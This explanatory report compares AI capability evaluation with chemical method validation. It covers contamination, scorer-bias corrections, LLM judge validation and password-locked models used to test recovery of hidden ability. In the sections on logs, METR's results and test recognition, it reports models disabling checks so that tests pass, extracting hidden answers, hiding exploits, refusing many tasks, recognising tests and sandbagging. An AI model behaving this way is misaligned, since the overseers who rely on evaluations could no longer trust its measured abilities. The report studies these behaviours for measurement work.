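Rewording the old tasks gives a more precise comparison, since each task serves as its own control and the difficulty hardly changes. It works well for exam questions, where the evaluator can change the numbers so that the answer changes too. But rewording a fault report leaves the repair the same, so a model that remembers the repair will pass both versions.

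The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests keeping questions or answers private to reduce contamination. In July, NIST (2026) launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a programme that does this for other organisations' data. Organisations submit an original dataset that nobody else can access and a task to perform on it. Developers submit models, and NIST runs them in a closed environment and publishes the scores with their uncertainty. The programme began with three tests and results from one model, and NIST hopes to have hundreds of tests eventually. According to NIST's *FAQs*, the first three cover quantum dots, genomics and events in video. All three are image-analysis tasks, according to Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*.

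Withholding the test data guards against contamination as long as nobody leaks it, but it has no effect on refusals, broken tools or a scorer that accepts bad answers. It also doesn't make a score apply to a wider range of data or tasks. NIST warns against expecting similar performance on new data and tasks when the test set is small.

### Reading the logs for shortcuts

CAISI separates training contamination from what it calls solution contamination, in which the model finds the answer during the test. Solution contamination can happen even when the tasks are newer than the model, so a comparison with fresh tasks may miss it, and the evaluator has to read the logs to find it.

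In late 2025, Hamin and Edelman reported on a search of CAISI's old logs for evaluation cheating, which used an AI tool and had people confirm each successful case. They define evaluation cheating as a model exploiting a gap between what a task is intended to measure and how the evaluator implemented it, in a way that undermines the measurement. AISI uses "cheating" in a similar sense, without necessarily implying an intention to deceive.

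| Test | How the model passed | Share of logs (lower bound) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cybench: security puzzles with a hidden string to find | Found the string or a walkthrough online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified: real software faults | Looked up a later version of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks so that the tests passed | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's internal version): attacks on known weaknesses | Crashed the server by flooding it instead of using the weakness | 4.8% |

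Three of these rates are too small to matter for most decisions. The 4.8% rate is large enough to reorder models with similar scores. It came largely from particular tasks among the 15, each with a loophole that several models found. An evaluator can repair such tasks. Models failed at cheating much more often than they succeeded. Every model in CAISI's analysis of guessing tried to guess the hidden string on at least one Cybench task, and none succeeded.

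CAISI has since started running coding evaluations fully offline, as its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* explains, and its CVE-Bench prompt now warns the model that causing the right outcome without using the weakness will count as a failure. CAISI also recommends removing version histories and leftover files that reveal solutions. The software-repair test needs all three changes because each project copy comes from a public repository where the repair already exists.

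Searching logs is itself a measurement, and it has errors. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, tested two language models as log scanners against human graders. They looked for four flaws: access to the answer, failing tools, tasks open to guessing, and unclear answer formats. At the extremes, one scanner caught 17% of the logs with failing tools, and the other caught 93% of the logs with tasks open to guessing. The scanners did find real problems, including one in CORE-Bench, which tests whether models can reproduce published research. The task was to run an analysis and report the labels on the resulting plot, but the model read the labels in the plotting code without running the analysis.

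The better scanner caught 70% of the logs in which the model had access to the answer and wrongly flagged 16% of the clean ones. Suppose 25 of the 500 logs from the software-repair test contain a leaked answer. The scanner would flag about 18 of them, along with 76 clean logs. Someone would have to read all of the flagged logs, about 94, to confirm the 18, and the scanner would miss the other 7. CAISI found that its reviewer models became more reliable when it gave them the intended solution and combined the verdicts of several models.

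Mohl and colleagues also calculated how many clean logs it takes to conclude that a flaw is rare. If a share *p* of the logs contains the flaw and the reader notices a share *s* of those, the chance that *n* logs all look clean is (1 − *ps*)ⁿ. To rule out a rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence, a person who notices 80% of cases needs about 75 clean logs, and a scanner that notices half needs about 120. A rate of 5% could add 5 points to the repair score, which is half the error the company accepts. Ruling out 2% would take about 190 logs for the person and 300 for the scanner. These figures assume that the logs are independent, but five attempts at one task aren't independent if that task has a leak.

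Logs don't always show whether a pass came from the capability. On one CVE-Bench task, a model used a secret key that it hadn't looked for or found during the test. Neither the human grader nor the two scanners could determine whether this was contamination or fair use of public knowledge. Asking the model doesn't help much either. AISI found that models described their own attempted cheating as wrong less than half the time, and often didn't reason about it in writing.

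### METR's three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 the research organisation METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks, and the result depended almost entirely on how METR treated cheating. METR reports a 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half of the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person.

METR (2026) counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task disallows. It detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had run in the same harness. In one case, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

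| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR considers reliable |

Each treatment makes a different assumption about what would have happened if the model hadn't cheated. Counting the attempts as failures assumes that it would have failed, which underestimates a model that cheated on a task it could have solved. Counting them as successes assumes that it would have succeeded. Discarding them assumes that cheating is unrelated to difficulty, and it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

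METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It judged that the model's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI also had to review and approve the post, and METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

The same choice can decide the company's purchase. Suppose a model passes 415 of 500 attempts, and the logs show that 40 of those passes came from shortcuts.

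- Counting the shortcuts as successes gives 83%.
- Discarding them gives 375 out of 460, or about 82%.
- Counting them as failures gives 375 out of 500, or 75%.

With an uncertainty of ±10 points, either of the first two scores would show that the model is above the 70% line, but the last would not. The evaluator therefore has to add the scoring rule to the analysis plan before the test begins. If the prompt states the rules and shortcuts count as failures, the score is the share of tasks that the model solves within the rules. Where possible, it is better to close the loophole and rerun the affected tasks, so that nobody has to guess what an honest attempt would have produced.

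### Interference that lowers the score

Evaluators can miss interference in this direction because a failed attempt affects the score the same way whatever caused it. In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) describe a cybersecurity evaluation with an unexpectedly low score. Some of the logs showed that the model had declined key steps, often calling them too dangerous. The researchers then searched all the logs for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry". The search found a few refusals but missed others that were clear to a human reader, so they couldn't use it to measure how much refusals had lowered the score. Mohl and colleagues cite an audit by the UK institute in which one model refused roughly 30% of its tasks by submitting a refusal as its answer.

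Unclear instructions cause a similar problem. One CORE-Bench task requires the colour of a line in a plot, and the scorer accepts "blue" but not "light blue". On the benchmark's medium-difficulty tasks, trouble setting up the software environment was by far the most common reason for failure. CORE-Bench is partly meant to test that setup, so a reader has to know what a test is for before calling a tool failure interference.

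The matching experiment is to remove the suspected cause and rerun the failed attempts. Suppose the logs show that 15 of the 125 failures happened because a package was missing. The evaluator installs the package, and 9 of the 15 attempts now pass, which raises the score from 75% to about 77%. A fair comparison requires doing this for every model. If the evaluator looks for such causes only when a favoured model does badly, that model's score will rise relative to the others.

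### Comparing with a second test

A second test of the same ability can reveal unsuspected interferents, as long as the two tests don't share them. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) looked for agreement between tests of the same ability across 56 benchmarks and 53 models. They labelled each benchmark with a concept such as reasoning or knowledge, ranked the models on each one, and calculated how closely the rankings matched. Two reasoning benchmarks should agree more closely than either does with a knowledge benchmark.

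Capability benchmarks for different concepts often ranked models as similarly as benchmarks for the same concept did. In some cases, benchmarks with the same format agreed better than benchmarks for the same concept. The tests may measure something other than the abilities they are named for, or the abilities may rise together, since newer and larger models tend to be better at most things. Rankings alone can't distinguish these explanations, so agreement between two capability benchmarks is much weaker evidence than agreement between two methods for measuring lead.

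The evaluator of the software-repair test can get stronger evidence from a second test that differs from the first in as many ways as possible. For example, the company's engineers could give the model 30 faults that nobody has repaired yet and judge the results by hand. These faults have no published repair to remember and no hidden tests to exploit. If the model did far worse on them than on the main test, the evaluator would have a reason to check whether it took a shortcut on the main test.

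### When the model recognises the test

Unlike lead in a laboratory, a language model might behave differently because it is being tested. It might deliberately underperform, or use what it knows about tests to find a shortcut.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models a few questions about each, such as whether it was an evaluation. They report AUROC, which here is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1.0. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. In each of the three closed model families, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model scored highest.

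Li and colleagues treat their figures as an upper bound on awareness, since a model that can't spot a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. That assumes the models answered honestly, which nobody has tested. The identity of the model that wrote a conversation is also an interferent. Every judge rated real conversations written by Claude models as less test-like than those by other models, and the writing model's identity explained about 11% of the variation in ratings of real conversations. A set of questions chosen for one model also understated another's awareness by up to 0.08, more than half of the gap between the best and worst of the 12.

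A model that can recognise a test may not act on it, and the evidence that models do is mixed. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a testing organisation, in which suppressing a model's reasoning about being tested increased its covert behaviour, and adding such reasoning reduced it. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment in which adding or removing explicit remarks about being tested had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. The clearest effects are on safety-related behaviour, and they don't establish that models score lower on capability tests they recognise.

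An evaluator can check for a direct effect by running the tuning tasks in two versions, one with as few signs of a test as possible and one that tells the model it is being tested. Folder names would be among the first signs to remove, since Dubois and colleagues mention an evaluation whose error messages revealed a folder named "benchmark". A difference in score would show that telling the model matters. Equal scores would be less informative, because the model may have recognised both versions as tests. On several of the benchmarks that Li and colleagues studied, three leading models gave an average probability above 0.83 that the transcript came from a test.

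Sandbagging is harder still to detect, because a model that consistently underperforms produces the same results as a weak one. Dubois and colleagues recommend checking logs for one warning sign, a model that solves hard tasks but fails easy ones. This pattern can also have innocent causes, such as a broken tool in the easy task. None of the checks in this section can rule out sandbagging, and there is no experiment in chemistry to copy.

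### Why a selectivity study ages

A chemist can add a known amount of an interferent and measure how the reading changes, but an evaluator can't give a commercial model memorised repairs that add exactly five points to its score. The closest substitute is a model organism, a model that researchers train to show a particular behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes one with a marker that labels test awareness in each case, so researchers can check a detection method against known answers. The result applies only to the trained model, and the same behaviour may be hidden differently in a model that wasn't trained to show it.

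The list of interferents also changes with new models. Among the models that CAISI examined on Cybench, only o3 and GPT-5 succeeded by finding answers online, and both were newer and more capable than most of the rest. A selectivity study on the earlier models would have found nothing wrong with internet access. NIST expects that cheating may become a larger threat if more capable models are also better at finding new ways to do it. But AISI found no clear relationship between capability and the rate of cheating attempts, and thinks the details of training matter a great deal. All five models it tested tried to cheat on its cybersecurity tasks, and their methods varied widely. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. An evaluator therefore can't predict a new model's rate from its predecessor's and has to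 measure it.

For the software-repair test, the do-nothing result carries over to new models as long as the tasks and the scorer stay the same. The other checks involve a model, so the evaluator has to repeat them for each new one. The entry check for new models also needs to change, because it covers only the logs of failed attempts, and shortcuts appear in the passes. Reading all 50 logs would help, but if the reader notices 80% of shortcuts, 50 clean logs rule out only shortcut rates above about 7%. The evaluator therefore also has to scan the logs of the full 500-attempt run before reporting the score.

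## Bias: comparing scores with a known value

To estimate a method's bias, a laboratory needs a reference value from outside the method. OIV describes three sources for that value: a certified reference material, a known amount of the substance added to a sample, and a second method the laboratory already trusts.

### Finding bias in the lead test

Suppose the laboratory buys water with a certified lead content of 10.0 ± 0.8 micrograms per litre. The chemist measures it on ten different days, because anything unusual about one day could affect all of that day's results. The mean is 10.2, so the estimated bias is +0.2, with an uncertainty of about ±0.8 that comes almost entirely from the certificate. The laboratory has found no sign of bias, but its results could still be 1 microgram per litre too high. As a standard deviation, this uncertainty is 0.4, the figure used in calculating the 9.4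 ± 1.0 result. A certificate with a smaller uncertainty would reduce it far more than another hundred measurements.

A laboratory without a suitable reference material can add a known amount of lead to a sample and check how much of it the method finds. For example, a chemist measures 4.0 micrograms of lead per litre in a bottle of tap water, adds 5.0 micrograms per litre to another portion, and measures 8.6. The method has found 4.6 of the added 5.0, a recovery of 92%. But the added lead is dissolved, while some of the lead already in the water clings to particles and may be harder to release, so a method could recover all of the added lead and still miss some of the original. OIV therefore says that poor recovery certainly indicates bias, but good recovery doesn't guarantee that there is none.

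To use a reference method, the chemist measures a range of real samples with both the new method and the reference method, then checks whether the differences between the paired results average to zero. This is most useful when the new method is a variation on an established one.

### Why no model has a certified capability value

A chemist can make a sample of known concentration by dissolving a weighed amount of pure lead in a known volume of pure water, but there is no equivalent way to make a model with a known capability. Capability scores also depend on the procedure used to measure them. For methods of this kind, OIV treats method bias as zero by convention and warns that reference materials are unlikely to be available. An individual laboratory can still introduce bias in how it carries out the procedure.

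The European fibre project avoided this by certifying each food separately for five methods. AI evaluators could do something similar with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and keep unchanged. Ten organisations would run the software-repair test on it, and their average would become the reference value for that procedure. An evaluator that got 55% when the others averaged 62% would know to look for a fault in its own set-up. But the average would include any error that all ten shared, such as faulty test code.

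Setting the method's bias to zero by convention isn't good enough for the company either, because it wants to know how often the model actually repairs a fault, and the test code can give wrong results. The evaluator's prompts may also have left some of the model's ability unused.

The evaluator must therefore estimate two errors. Scorer bias is the error in the score caused by wrong marks. Elicitation shortfall is the amount by which the fixed procedure understates what the company could get from the same model in the same harness. Scorer bias is easier to estimate because people can check the marks by hand.

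### The SWE-bench audits

SWE-bench Verified works much like the software-repair test. Its 500 tasks come from public software projects. In 2024, three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks to remove faulty ones.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published in February, describes an audit of 138 of those tasks, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model hadn't solved them consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked the faults they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks, or about 82. OpenAI's summary describes all of these as tests that reject correct solutions, but its breakdown is slightly broader:

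- In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests demand details of the solution that the task description doesn't. One test loads a function by a name that appears nowhere in the description, so a correct repair that uses another name fails.
- In 18.8%, the tests check for features that the description leaves out. One task describes a single fault, but its tests come from a change that repaired three.
- The other 5.1% have miscellaneous problems.

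The 82 tasks make up 16% of the benchmark. If no honest attempt could pass any of them, the highest honest score would be about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so problems in the test code would account for about 16 of the 19 percentage points between that score and 100%.

However, OpenAI audited only tasks that a model often failed, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the other 362 tasks, and the audit gives little evidence of how often the tests accept broken repairs.

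Running the tests on the published repair wouldn't have shown which ones were too strict. The same people usually wrote both, so the repair passes even if the tests require a function name that only that repair uses. To find such tests, an evaluator needs correct repairs by other people or models.

Strict tests also don't affect all models equally. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, its reasoning included information from the project's release notes about a parameter that the tests needed but the description didn't explicitly require. A test like this lowers the score of a model that has only the description, but not of a model that has memorized the relevant details of the project.

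OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement and then audited that too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) reports the audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks, which went through two separate reviews. AI agents under human supervision judged 200 broken (27.4% of the 731), and engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. The reviewers looked only at flagged tasks, so they would have missed any broken tasks that the filter didn't flag.

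This audit found errors in both directions. Some tasks had strict tests or vague or misleading descriptions, and some had tests too weak to catch incomplete repairs. The engineers named weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%.

The share of broken tasks isn't the same as the bias. Excluding tasks with weak tests, the agents still counted about 23% of the benchmark as broken. If no model could pass those tasks, the highest possible score would be 77%, but the best model had reached 80.3%. Models must therefore be passing some of the broken tasks by luck, memory or other means. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking service Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' recorded histories.

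Scorer errors also occur outside software repair. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) had three experts review 496 attempts at tasks from four tool-use benchmarks. The experts disagreed with the official verdict on 92 attempts (18.5%), including both false passes and false failures. Some of the researchers work for a company, and the paper promotes their own benchmark, so an independent repeat of the audit would be useful.

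A disagreement rate of 18.5% can shift scores by less than 18.5 points, because false passes and false failures partly cancel. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), which checks whether items recommended by language models exist in a catalogue, the judge made 8 false positives and 16 false negatives, but these 24 errors moved the measured rate by only 4 points. To correct a score, the evaluator needs the rate of each kind of error.

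### Correcting a score for scorer errors

Sensitivity is the share of correct repairs that the scorer passes, and specificity is the share of broken repairs that it fails. The observed score is made up of the correct repairs that pass plus the broken ones that pass:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

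Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it the same way. The formula works for any scorer that gives a pass or fail, including test code.

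For the software-repair test, the evaluator takes one attempt by the model at each of the 300 tasks outside the final set. The company's engineers mark these attempts by hand without seeing the test code's results. They judge 200 repairs correct, and the test code passed 180 of these, so its sensitivity is 0.90. They judge the other 100 broken, and the test code rejected 97 of these, so its specificity is 0.97. The trial run's observed score was 62%.

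(0.62 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.59 / 0.87 = 67.8%

The test code accepts a few broken repairs but rejects many more correct ones, so the 62% was about 6 points too low. The marking would take about 54 hours at the rate Vaghasiya and colleagues report, roughly 11 minutes per attempt.

The evaluator can't add 6 points to every score, because the bias depends on the model's true rate. With these error rates, scores are too low when the true rate is above 23% and too high when it is below. A model that repairs 10% of the faults would score 11.7%, because broken repairs that pass would outnumber correct repairs that fail.

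### Choosing attempts to mark

The evaluator should choose attempts for marking without regard to the test code's verdict, or else weight the passes and failures by their real shares. If the engineers instead marked 100 passes and 100 failures and pooled them without weighting, the same error rates would give about 98 correct repairs among the passes and 18 among the failures. The sensitivity would appear to be 98/116, or 84%, because the sample contains too many failures and so too many wrongly rejected repairs. The corrected score would come out at about 73% instead of 67.8%, above the company's line instead of below it.

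The correction also adds uncertainty. Dividing by 0.87 increases any random error in the 62% by about 15%. The two error rates are also estimates, and by Lee and colleagues' formula, basing them on 300 marks adds uncertainty with a standard deviation of about 1.8 points, mostly from the sensitivity. Under their rule for dividing up the marks, the sample here would have about three correct repairs for every broken one, fairly close to what the engineers happened to get.

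The correction can fail when there are too few human labels. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, one catalogue had only three human-labelled items for estimating specificity, and three of its four corrected rates were below zero.

If the engineers can identify the faulty tests, fixing them is better than correcting the average score for their errors, because a correction leaves individual attempts with the wrong marks. The new test code is a new scorer, so the evaluator then has to measure both rates again.

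### Validating an LLM judge against human marks

Many capability tests use an LLM judge to grade answers that test code can't check. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls validation against human judgements one of the most important procedural differences when moving from human to automated grading. The experiment is the same as for test code. People mark a representative sample of answers without seeing the judge's grades, settle their disagreements by a fixed rule, and calculate the judge's sensitivity and specificity.

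The overall rate of agreement with human graders is a poor measure of a judge's bias. If 90% of the answers are correct, a judge that approves every answer will agree with the graders 90% of the time, but it would also give a very weak model a score of 100%.

Lee and colleagues tested the correction on Chatbot Arena, where users vote on which of two anonymous models gave the better response. They used a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, as the judge, treated the users' votes as the truth, and estimated the judge's error rates from 10% of the comparisons. The correction reduced the bias for all six models they studied. The 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 points wide.

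People who can mark a sample could also report the average of their own marks without using the judge. Lee and colleagues calculated that if the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85% for the corrected score to vary less than the average of the same number of human marks. This holds even if the judge can grade an unlimited number of answers. None of the seven judges they tried on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was on an easier benchmark.

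### One correction for several models

Measuring the judge's error rates once and applying them to every model saves expensive hand marking, but it can give badly wrong results. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows this by comparing Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on the biology questions of the MMLU-Pro benchmark, where the true answers are known. Gemma 3's true score was 4.8 points higher.

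| Estimate, with Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 3 minus Qwen 2.5, in points | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True difference | +4.8 | |
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Corrected, one set of error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Corrected, separate error rates for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Human marks for each model, adjusted by the judge | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

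The correction divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, known as Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. Here it was about 0.38 for Qwen 2.5's answers and only 0.09 for Gemma 3's, so the judge could hardly tell Gemma 3's right answers from its wrong ones. Dividing by a small number magnifies any mismatch between the error rates the evaluator uses and the real ones. The shared correction moved an already wrong estimate further from the true value and gave an interval that excludes that value.

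The last row of the table uses a different estimator, PPI++. It starts from a model's average human mark and adjusts it by a fraction of the difference between the judge's scores on the full test and on the marked sample. The fraction is smaller when the judge is worse. PPI++ correctly put Gemma 3 ahead but overstated its lead. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, and the difference in J between models, as warning signs, not pass marks.

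The error rates don't always differ between models. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the judge understated the rate by 4.1 points on items from Claude and by 3.9 points on items from three other models, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Test code can have the same problem. Suppose a second model really repairs 75% of the faults, but it often names new functions in its own way, so the test code passes only 80% of its correct repairs. The model will score about 61%. An evaluator who corrects this with the first model's error rates will report 66%, and the company will turn down a model it should have bought. The evaluator therefore has to measure the error rates separately for each of the three models in the validation plan. OIV recommends something similar when a class of samples includes different kinds, such as clay, sand and peat soils. The laboratory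 estimates the bias on each kind and counts the spread of the biases as a further source of uncertainty.

### Recovering an ability that someone planted

Grading a model's answers, however carefully, doesn't show how well it could have done with a better prompt. In the closest laboratory experiment, chemists add a known amount of lead to a sample and measure how much the method finds. The AI version uses a password-locked model, an approach Greenblatt and colleagues introduced in 2024. Researchers train the model to do well when the prompt contains a password and badly when it doesn't. Its score with the password gives the planted ability, and an evaluator without the password then tries to bring out as much of that ability as possible.

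A locked model's low scores shouldn't come from declining to answer. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) describes building locked models for coding by training them on correct solutions when the password is present and on a weaker model's attempts when it isn't. Without the password, the locked model then writes plausible but bad code, much as a weak model would.

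For the software-repair test, a separate team locks an open-weight model, using faults that aren't among the 400 tasks. With the password, the model repairs 60% of the final tasks, after correction for the test code's errors. The evaluator knows neither the password nor the 60%. Following the fixed procedure, it tries up to 20 prompts on the 296 tuning tasks. The best one includes a few worked examples of repairs. With that prompt, the model repairs 57% of the final tasks, so the recovery is 57/60, or 95%. Both runs use 20 attempts per task instead of five, which keeps the chance error in the 3-point gap to about ±3 points.

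The evaluator has to work blind because people search differently when they know what is hidden. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a team had to find models that were deliberately underperforming. The researchers tried several promising techniques only after the game, when they knew the answers, so they don't count the techniques' success as strong evidence that the team could have won.

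The invented 95% is on the optimistic side. *Reference-Grafting* cites earlier work in which only fine-tuning (further training on examples) unlocked models that write code. Its own technique, which changes the model's internal activity as the model writes, matched fine-tuning across eleven locked models and also worked on three code-writing models. An evaluator who can only send prompts to a commercial model can't use either method.

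### Recovery depends on how the ability was hidden

*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) compares several elicitation methods on two versions of the model Mistral that hide an ability in different ways. One has a password lock, and the other underwent circuit breaking. The table gives the accuracy each method reached.

| Elicitation method | Password-locked | Circuit-broken |
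| --- | --- | --- |
| Writing the start of the answer for the model | 57.0% | 60.8% |
| Showing five worked examples | 57.8% | 26.8% |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 28.2% | 58.4% |
| Adding random noise to the model's internal numbers | 15.6% | 0.0% |

Of these methods, worked examples recovered the most from the password-locked model, but less than half as much from the circuit-broken one. Fine-tuning showed the opposite pattern, and its results on the locked model varied widely between trials. An evaluator who checked a procedure on only one kind of hidden ability could easily draw the wrong conclusion about the other.

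Password locks may also be unusually easy to open. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) reports that inserting the stored internal state of a password led to complete recovery on the password locks of all three models it tested. A wrong password worked as well as the right one. Leaving off the marks around the password lowered recovery to 60–70%. Part of a password could bring back part of the ability.

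Real shortfalls may be harder to overcome. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* cautions that password-locked models may be easier to elicit than models that underperform because of their own goals or reasoning. The study had only ten models and one team, so it gives no statistical guarantees. Ordinary shortfalls have other causes, such as a prompt that leads the model to misread its tools.

### Comparing with stronger elicitation

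An evaluator can also look for a shortfall in its score for the model it is actually testing by having another team try harder to get a high score. This is the counterpart of a reference method. Suppose the other team spends ten times as long on the model, with the same harness, step limit and tuning tasks, and gets 63% on the final tasks, compared with the evaluator's 62%. After the scorer correction, the scores are 69.0% and 67.8%, a gap small enough to be chance.

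The comparison can show that the usual procedure misses something, but matching scores don't prove that the procedure is complete, because both teams may have overlooked the same prompt. The method that takes more resources may not be the stronger one. On the password-locked Mistral model, fine-tuning reached less than half the accuracy achieved with five worked examples. Fine-tuning can also teach a model something new, and then the higher score is no longer evidence about the original model.

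### A one-sided allowance

The evaluator reports 67.8% and says that incomplete elicitation may have made the score about 3 points too low. The report allows only for a score that is too low, because the experiments test for ability that the procedure missed and give no reason to think it overstated what the model can do. The evaluator does not divide 67.8% by the recovery of 0.95, which would give 71.4% and move the model above the company's line.

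The evaluator doesn't correct for the shortfall because the 95% recovery rate comes from a different model with a different kind of obstacle, a password lock in an open-weight model. The scorer's error rates, by contrast, come from the tested model's own attempts. The table of Mistral results shows that such a recovery rate may be a poor guide to other cases, so the tested model's own shortfall could be zero or 20 points. A correction would also credit the model with repairs that nobody has seen it make.

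So the 3 points aren't an upper limit. OIV's rule about added lead applies here. If the evaluator had recovered a score of only 30% against the planted 60%, it would have to improve its elicitation before testing anything else, but recovering 57% doesn't prove that it can elicit nearly all of other models' capabilities. Eurachem's *Evaluation of measurement uncertainty from in-house precision and recovery data* (2026) covers a milder version of this problem in chemistry, where different reference materials give different recoveries.

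How much the allowance matters depends on the decision. The company wants evidence that a model is good enough, so ability that nobody has managed to bring out is of little use to it. A government that wants evidence that a model can't help with an attack should add the allowance before comparing the score with its limit, and it has the most to lose if the allowance is too small.

### Human baselines

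A human baseline is the score people get on the same tasks. The network accepts validated, statistically robust baselines as a way to tell whether a score such as 10% is strong or poor.

A baseline can serve as a reference value for the test, but not for a model, just as a lead reading from one river can't serve as a reference value for another. People have already repaired every fault in the software-repair test in under a day, so competent engineers should be able to repair nearly all of them. Suppose the company's engineers attempt the 100 tasks with the same fault reports and no access to the published repairs, and the test code passes only 85 of their repairs. Colleagues then read the 15 rejected repairs and judge 11 of them correct. If the 85 that passed are all correct, the test code has wrongly rejected 11 of 96 correct repairs, so its sensitivity is about 0.89, close to the 0.90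 measured on the model's attempts. If a few of the 85 are broken, the sensitivity is slightly lower. The engineers' correct repairs are also the independent ones that an evaluator needs to find strict tests.

The main drawback is the time it takes. If each task takes an engineer up to a day, the baseline takes up to 100 working days. With only 20 tasks, the uncertainty would be about ±16 points, which isn't what the network means by robust. People who know the project will also do better than those who don't, so evaluators have to report who took part.

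Every value in this section that comes from human judgement also assumes that the judgement is correct. Lee and colleagues say openly that they treat human judgement as the truth, with any disagreement already resolved, and leave modelling disagreement to future work. In the SWE-bench Pro audit, the engineers judged 49 more tasks broken than the supervised agents did, which shows that the assumption can matter. A certified value for lead in water comes with an uncertainty, and hand marks should too. The evaluator can have two engineers mark each attempt separately and report how often the two disagreed before settling on a verdict.

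## Repeatability: running the same test again

Repeat results still vary after a correction for bias. To measure the repeatability of the lead test, the chemist takes ten portions from one bottle and puts each through the full procedure in one session, with the same instrument and acid. Suppose the ten results have a standard deviation of 0.2 micrograms per litre.

Chemists often multiply this figure by 2.8 to get a repeatability limit, which here is 0.56. Two single results should differ by no more than this limit 95% of the time. Readings of 9.1 and 9.5 from one bottle are within the limit, but readings of 9.1 and 9.9 suggest that something went wrong with one of them.

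An AI evaluator does the equivalent by running the full test again. Every task starts from a fresh copy of its project, and the model version, prompt, harness and settings stay the same. Rerunning only the hidden tests on saved repairs doesn't count, because it leaves out the model. The evaluator also has to turn off any caching that would return stored answers from an earlier run, since those would match even if the model's new answers would have differed.

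Suppose five runs of the 100 software-repair tasks score 64%, 59%, 66%, 61% and 60%. The mean is 62% and the standard deviation is 2.9 points, so two single runs of the same model could easily differ by as much as 8 points. All five runs use the same tuned prompt. A complete repeat would include the tuning, but trying 20 prompts on 296 tasks takes at least 5,920 attempts, about 12 times the 500 in these five runs. The evaluator can repeat the tuning only two or three times, and has to report that the 2.9 points exclude the variation it causes.

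### Why scores vary even at temperature zero

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and a setting called temperature controls how randomly the software chooses among them. At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token, so the same input should give the same output.

In practice, running the same test again often doesn't produce the same text. Computers round numbers, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. Servers also process requests from many customers in batches, and the size of a batch affects how the chips divide up the arithmetic. These tiny differences can change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model chooses. Every later token depends on the earlier ones, so the two texts then diverge. In a repair test,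 the model might open a different file first and end up with a different repair.

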